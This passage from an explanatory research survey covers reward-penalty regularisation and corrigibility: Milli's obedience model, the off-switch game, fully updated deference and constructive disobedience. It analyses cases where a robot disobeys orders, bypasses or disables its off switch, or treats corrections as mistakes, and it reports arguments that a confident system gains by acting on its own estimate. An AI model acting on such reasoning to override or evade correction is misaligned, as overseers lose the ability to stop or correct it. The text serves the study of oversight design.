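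Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Switching from actions to states made the largest difference, especially for glucose. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less, and for the chatbot its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward.

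The last two rows are blank for the chatbot because a complete answer counts as a single action, which makes the two comparisons equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the comparisons to differ when developers train models over long conversations or with tools, because small changes at each step can then add up, as they did with the insulin.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty for DPO-style training. In the related family of Rényi divergences, order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that orders above 1 limit the rise in reward for a class of heavy-tailed distributions where the KL divergence doesn't.

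They tested this on a small language model. Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so to create extreme scores they raised the learned reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model judged the results. Quality rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with divergences of order 2 to 10 as the penalty. However, they used the same λ for every order, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

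All of these penalties rely on the reference model being a sound guide. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a reference model only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out every action that people would never take, and a strong optimiser can exploit the ones it leaves possible. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which would stop the system from doing anything the person *might* never do. Sometimes this would leave no permitted action, so a person would have to be available to step in.

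### Training without the penalty

Since 2025, many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Its method grades mathematics answers with a program instead of a reward model. A model trained this way scored 50 on a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for one trained with a standard method, but the paper attributes the gain to other changes, so the result doesn't show what removing the penalty contributed.

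In a more direct test, described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with a coefficient of just 0.001 pulled the model almost all the way back to its reference during the second stage of training. The model's competition score then stopped improving, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. The survey lists several other projects that dropped the penalty, and two that kept it and still reported large gains. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of the OLMo 2 models also kept the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, when training with checkable rewards.

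Some projects drop the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point for purely practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the two processors used didn't have enough memory for both the model and its reference.

Removing the penalty is easier to defend when a program checks the answers, because there is no learned reward whose errors could grow. But a developer who removes it needs another way to keep answers varied. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, every model that is always right scores the same, including one that only ever gives a single memorised solution. When the penalty is kept, as λ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which preserves the variety among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses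 this argument to support viewing the penalty as a choice of target distribution.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) treats the penalty's strength as a setting to choose for each subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes the penalty in the standard recipe for rewards learned from people. It also tells developers to test the finished model on fresh human judgements, because a high learned reward isn't enough.

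Newer methods try to keep the model where the reward is accurate, which may not be where the model started. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links a reward model's accuracy to how flat the training objective is around the solution, and steers training towards flatter regions. This did better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments. Models trained this way on human feedback won more comparisons judged by GPT, and with rule-based mathematics rewards, the method stopped the model from focusing too much on the format of its answers. In the same paper, periodically replacing the reference model with the current one also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards, even though the model drifted further from its starting point.

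## Should a system ever act against an instruction?

If a learned reward function is wrong, a person can still step in by giving the system an order or switching it off. But orders and stop signals are also feedback, and people sometimes give the wrong ones. A system that treats an order as fallible evidence will occasionally estimate that a different action would serve the person better. It can then defer, letting the person's decision stand, or act on its own estimate.

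### Obedience and autonomy advantage

Milli and colleagues study this choice in a simple model. At each step, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides what to do. Both try to earn the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, which is a weighted sum of features such as time and dirt on the rug. The robot must infer the weights from the orders so far, and the person sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one. The steps are independent, so no action affects what is possible later.

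If $o_n$ is the $n$th order and $a_n$ is what the robot does, then the robot's obedience $O_n$ and its autonomy advantage $\Delta_n$ are

$$O_n=P(a_n=o_n)\qquad \Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a_n)-R(o_n)\big]$$

Obedience is the probability that a robot follows a person's order. Autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot expects to earn compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to do better than the person's own decisions.

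Suppose the dish-carrying robot is told that the detour and the short path differ by one unit of reward, but not which is better. The owner has ordered the detour nine times and today orders the short path. With β = 1, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that the detour is better, so the robot's expected reward is almost one unit higher if it takes the detour than if it obeys. If the owner had ordered the short path on the first day, the odds would have been 2.7 to 1 in its favour, and the robot would have obeyed.

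Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. On average, it gets at least as much reward as a blindly obedient robot, because following the order is always one of its options. They also prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person never errs, the latest order is the best action under every reward function that fits the orders so far. The robot eventually learns enough to recognise some of a fallible person's mistakes.

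Any robot whose estimate converges on the true reward function reaches the largest possible advantage after enough orders. By then it obeys only the orders that are right, so the share of orders it obeys equals the share that are right.

In a simulation with ten actions and ten features, a robot that used the maximum-likelihood estimate of a person's preferences earned more reward than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed less and less as it learned. Less rational people eventually gained more from the robot's autonomy, but they had to wait longer because their orders revealed less about what they wanted.

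How a robot estimates the reward affects how obedient it is at the start. After a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make that order most probable. As long as the designer limits the size of the weights, it therefore follows the order if any weights could make it the best action. This means it follows the first order whenever a robot using some other estimate would. A robot that uses its full posterior might not follow that order, because its prior can outweigh one order. Milli and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the simpler maximum-likelihood estimate: this early obedience, and that a wrong β doesn't change what the robot does.

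### When the robot's model leaves something out

These guarantees assume that the robot's reward function includes every feature the owner cares about. Suppose it covers only time and dirt. One route is quick and clean, another is slow and dirty, and a third is halfway between them on both counts. The owner orders the third route because it is the only one that avoids a sleeping guest. Whatever weights the robot gives to time and dirt, one of the other routes scores at least as well, so the order looks like a mistake.

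In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues call this loss "rebellion regret". Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, because the extra features gave them more ways to explain an order as a good one. They still earned more than a blindly obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err toward including too many features.

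The researchers also propose a test that keeps the robot obedient if its model seems incomplete. The robot follows every order for a trial period. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were the only one it had seen. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass, since it treats the first order it sees as correct. If the robot fails too often, it keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate.

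With a trial of ten orders, robots whose models lacked features earned more reward with the test than without it, and robots with complete models did just as well in the long run. But the test detects a missing feature only when an order is wrong under every possible set of weights. If a robot chooses among ten actions and its model has nine of the ten relevant features, any given action is almost always the best under some set of weights, so the robot would pass the test despite its incomplete model.

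Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. The robot has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the person, while switching off is worth 0. Only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once (which includes disabling the switch), switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

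Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the robot proceed. The value of deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$W=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the robot thinks a trip is worth 2 units with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Setting off at once has an expected value of 1. If the robot waits for a perfectly rational owner to decide, the owner will stop the trip only if it is bad, which raises the expected value to 1.6. The robot does better by waiting even though it is fairly confident the trip is a good idea.

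If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision depends on $U$. If the power were equally likely to fail before a good trip or a bad one, a robot that waited to see whether it failed would learn nothing and lose some good trips.

People make mistakes, so a system that waits for their decision can also lose reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know when to stop it.

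To calculate the balance, they assume that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that

$$W=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

The first term is the benefit of learning from the person's decision. It grows with σ², which measures the robot's uncertainty, and with $\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$, the average slope of $\pi$. A steep slope means the person is much more likely to allow a good action than a bad one. If the person pressed the button at random, the slope would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

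The second term is the value lost to corrections, which are decisions that overrule the robot's best guess, such as stopping an action the robot expects to be good. If corrections were random, each would reduce value by |μ| on average.

The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution. Its density $f$ satisfies $(u-\mu)f(u)=-\sigma^2 f'(u)$, and integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$$

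If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves $\sigma^2\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-\mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)])$, where $1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$ is the probability that the person stops the robot. The calculation for a negative μ is similar.

The table works this out for μ = 1, with β = 1 for the noisy-rational person.

| Robot's uncertainty | Person | Benefit of information | Cost of interruptions | Value of deferring |
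|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | Rational | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| σ = 1 | Noisy-rational | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
| σ = 3 | Rational | 1.132 | 0.369 | 0.763 |
| σ = 3 | Noisy-rational | 0.991 | 0.387 | 0.604 |

With σ = 1, the robot estimates a 16 per cent chance that its action would do harm. A rational person would stop it in exactly those cases. The noisy-rational person would stop it 30 per cent of the time, sometimes for no good reason, so the robot does better by acting at once. With σ = 3, the chance of harm is 37 per cent and the possible harm is much greater, so the robot does better by letting the person check, even though that check is unreliable. For this person, checking becomes the better choice when σ rises above about 1.4.

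A designer who tries to make a robot safe by programming it to be more uncertain than the evidence justifies also makes it less useful. For example, if σ should be 1 and the designer sets it to 3, the robot will wait for the noisy-rational person and lose 0.125 units each time. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot earned the most when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced its earnings more when it had more actions to choose from, because it also became worse at picking which one to propose.

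### Needless stops and missed dangers

Real beliefs are often not normally distributed, and real mistakes often lean one way. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot needs only a few numbers: how likely its action is to be good or bad, how good or bad it would be on average, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. When the robot would otherwise act at once, their analysis implies that it should wait if

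$$\text{expected harm}\times\Pr(\text{person stops a bad action})>\text{expected benefit}\times\Pr(\text{person stops a good one})$$

For the trip described above, the expected harm is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the owner is wrong equally often about good and bad trips, waiting helps as long as they are wrong less than 27 per cent of the time. If the owner stops every bad trip but also some good ones, waiting helps as long as they stop less than 37.5 per cent of the good ones. If the owner never stops a good trip, waiting does no harm, however many bad trips they miss.

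The condition is easy to apply to someone with a systematic bias. An anxious owner who stops almost every trip gives the robot little reason to wait, while an inattentive one who rarely stops anything does no harm. But the anxious owner would probably be more upset to find that the robot had bypassed the switch. The model doesn't count this, because the person in it cares only about what the robot does, not about who decides.

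### Does the reason to defer last?

Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer, but learning reduces uncertainty. If μ and the person's β both stay at 1 while the robot learns, the value of deferring falls from 0.604 at σ = 3 to −0.125 at σ = 1, and approaches −0.27 as σ approaches zero. The robot therefore goes from deferring to the person to bypassing them, even though the person is as reliable as before.

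Once a system has learned everything it can from people, their corrections give it no new information. It may still be unsure what they want, but it can act on its average estimate without waiting for them. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn more about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself whether to stop.

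One reply is that a robot with a correct model does no harm by deferring less. It has learned to recognise mistakes, and the theorem of Milli and colleagues guarantees that it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. This argument is good when the robot is choosing between two routes to the kitchen, but much weaker for an off switch, which people want mainly in case the model is wrong.

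Another reply is that people keep learning things that the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with the exact utility function might lack a crucial fact about the world. For example, its owner may have noticed a cable that its camera missed. If the robot allows for this, each new situation brings uncertainty and a reason to wait. A robot that assumes its camera sees everything would have no such reason.

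Ryan Carey raised a further objection in 2018, that a wrong prior can leave a robot with no reason to defer from the start. Suppose the designer forgot about cables, and every reward function in the robot's prior makes the planned trip worth between 1 and 3 units. The owner sees the cable and presses the stop button. Because the prior gives zero probability to the trip being harmful, the robot can only treat this press, and any that follow, as mistakes, and it calculates that a working off switch can only reduce its reward.

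A designer can reduce this risk by including more features in the reward function, or by using the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. They also describe a robot that sometimes ignores its own estimate and obeys, with a probability that falls over time. If that probability never reached zero, the robot would still obey some of the time however confident it became, but it would also follow some orders that it had correctly recognised as mistakes.

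These measures still depend on the designer to foresee roughly what could go wrong. A switch that cuts the power regardless of the robot's estimate doesn't require that foresight, but a robot that expects to lose reward if somebody uses the switch has a reason to prevent them from reaching it. Designers therefore can't treat the switch and the reward function as separate problems.

### The off switch as a signalling game

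In the original game, the researchers set the robot's uncertainty as a number. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the uncertainty comes from learning. The person first sends the robot a set of choices they have made, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate the person's tastes with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values for each recipe. It can then make a new recipe, stick with the usual one or let the person decide.

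Suppose the robot expects the new recipe to be better by $m$, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the person misjudges each recipe by a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\tau$. When $m$ is positive, their formulas imply that deferring is worth

$$\frac{s^2}{v}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{v}\right)-m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{v}\right),\qquad v=\sqrt{s^2+2\tau^2}$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The first term is again the benefit of the information and the second the cost of interruptions. With $m$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, deferring is worth −0.09 when $s$ = 1 and 0.65 when $s$ = 3, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact form of the person's errors.

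Benavoli and colleagues prove the following about when deferring is the robot's best option.

| | Robot is certain of the person's tastes | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | As good as any other option | Always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Never best | Depends on the balance of benefit and cost |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a robot to defer to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. The researchers reach similar conclusions for people who can't tell similar options apart and people who can't reduce their several aims to a single score.

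If asking the person has any downside, a robot that is certain of their tastes never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes. An uncertain robot defers only if the benefit outweighs the downside. In the first row of the off-switch table, deferring to a rational person was worth 0.083, so a question that took 0.1 units of their attention wouldn't be worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a robot for communicating with them. Training a robot to avoid bothering its owner may also teach it to act without consulting them.

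The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its most probable estimate never deferred, as the theorem implies, because it treated that estimate as certain. Three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty, from a rough approximation to a much more exact one, led to similar decisions, so a designer can get most of the benefit without calculating the full posterior.

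A standard reward model also keeps a single best estimate of the reward. But the result applies only to systems that use their estimate to decide whether to accept a correction. A chatbot trained with a reward model doesn't use that model when a user tells it to stop, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot will resist correction.

Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot's prior is correct and that the person knows it, which they consider unlikely in practice. They don't settle how much the results depend on this, and suggest designing priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high. Such a prior would lose some reward whenever the robot was right, much as the inflated σ does in the off-switch game, but that may be acceptable when a mistake would be very harmful.

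### Objecting, asking and explaining

A robot can object to an instruction openly instead of silently obeying or disobeying it. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should be able to depart from instructions that are unsafe or defeat the team's purpose. *Constructive Disobedience* describes a robot that refuses a command only by appealing to a higher-level rule, norm or intention. For example, a warehouse robot might refuse to stack boxes in front of an emergency exit because that would break a safety rule the same people had given it.

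People care about the reasons a robot gives when it refuses. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed participants videos in which somebody told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The commands therefore varied in how wrong they were and how far they exceeded the robot's physical abilities. Participants chose which response they preferred, and the results suggest that a robot should consistently give the moral reason for refusing. Whether it should also mention its physical limits depended on the situation.

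The researchers illustrate the problem with a person who asks a robot to fetch a colleague's backpack, planning to break into the laptop inside. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would help. The experiment is about how to refuse commands that are clearly wrong, so it doesn't show how often people want a robot to overrule an instruction that is merely mistaken. In the coffee example, the order would harm somebody other than the person giving it. The models of Milli and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave out such cases because they include only the reward of the person in charge.

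When an instruction is ambiguous or badly worded, the robot can help the person work out what they meant. *Distill* (2026) presents an interface for this and a study of people instructing a hospital robot. In one version of the study, participants had to make sure that a patient received ibuprofen and a doctor in intensive care received an X-ray file, and in the other they chose their own goals. The interface turns their instructions into a sequence of steps, which they can filter, make more general and sort by priority. Someone who listed every corridor the robot should use may find that they care only about the ibuprofen arriving first. The robot can then change the route without acting against what the person wants.

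*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine that objects to a command also needs a chain of command, so that the user can override the objection and make it obey. Such an override differs from treating the user's reply as more evidence. Suppose the dish-carrying robot starts with odds of 7.4 to 1 that the detour is one unit better than the short path. The owner orders the short path, which lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1 when β = 1. The robot still favours the detour, so it explains why and asks the owner to confirm.

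If the owner thinks it over and confirms the order, their second answer is probably more reliable than the first. With a β of 3, it multiplies the odds for the short path by about 20, bringing them to 7.4 to 1. If the owner confirms without thinking, the second answer adds almost nothing, and a robot that acts on its estimate will still take the detour. If the owner can override the robot's estimate, the robot takes the short path in both cases. The owner sometimes loses a unit of reward, but they can also stop a robot that is confident in a wrong estimate of what they want.
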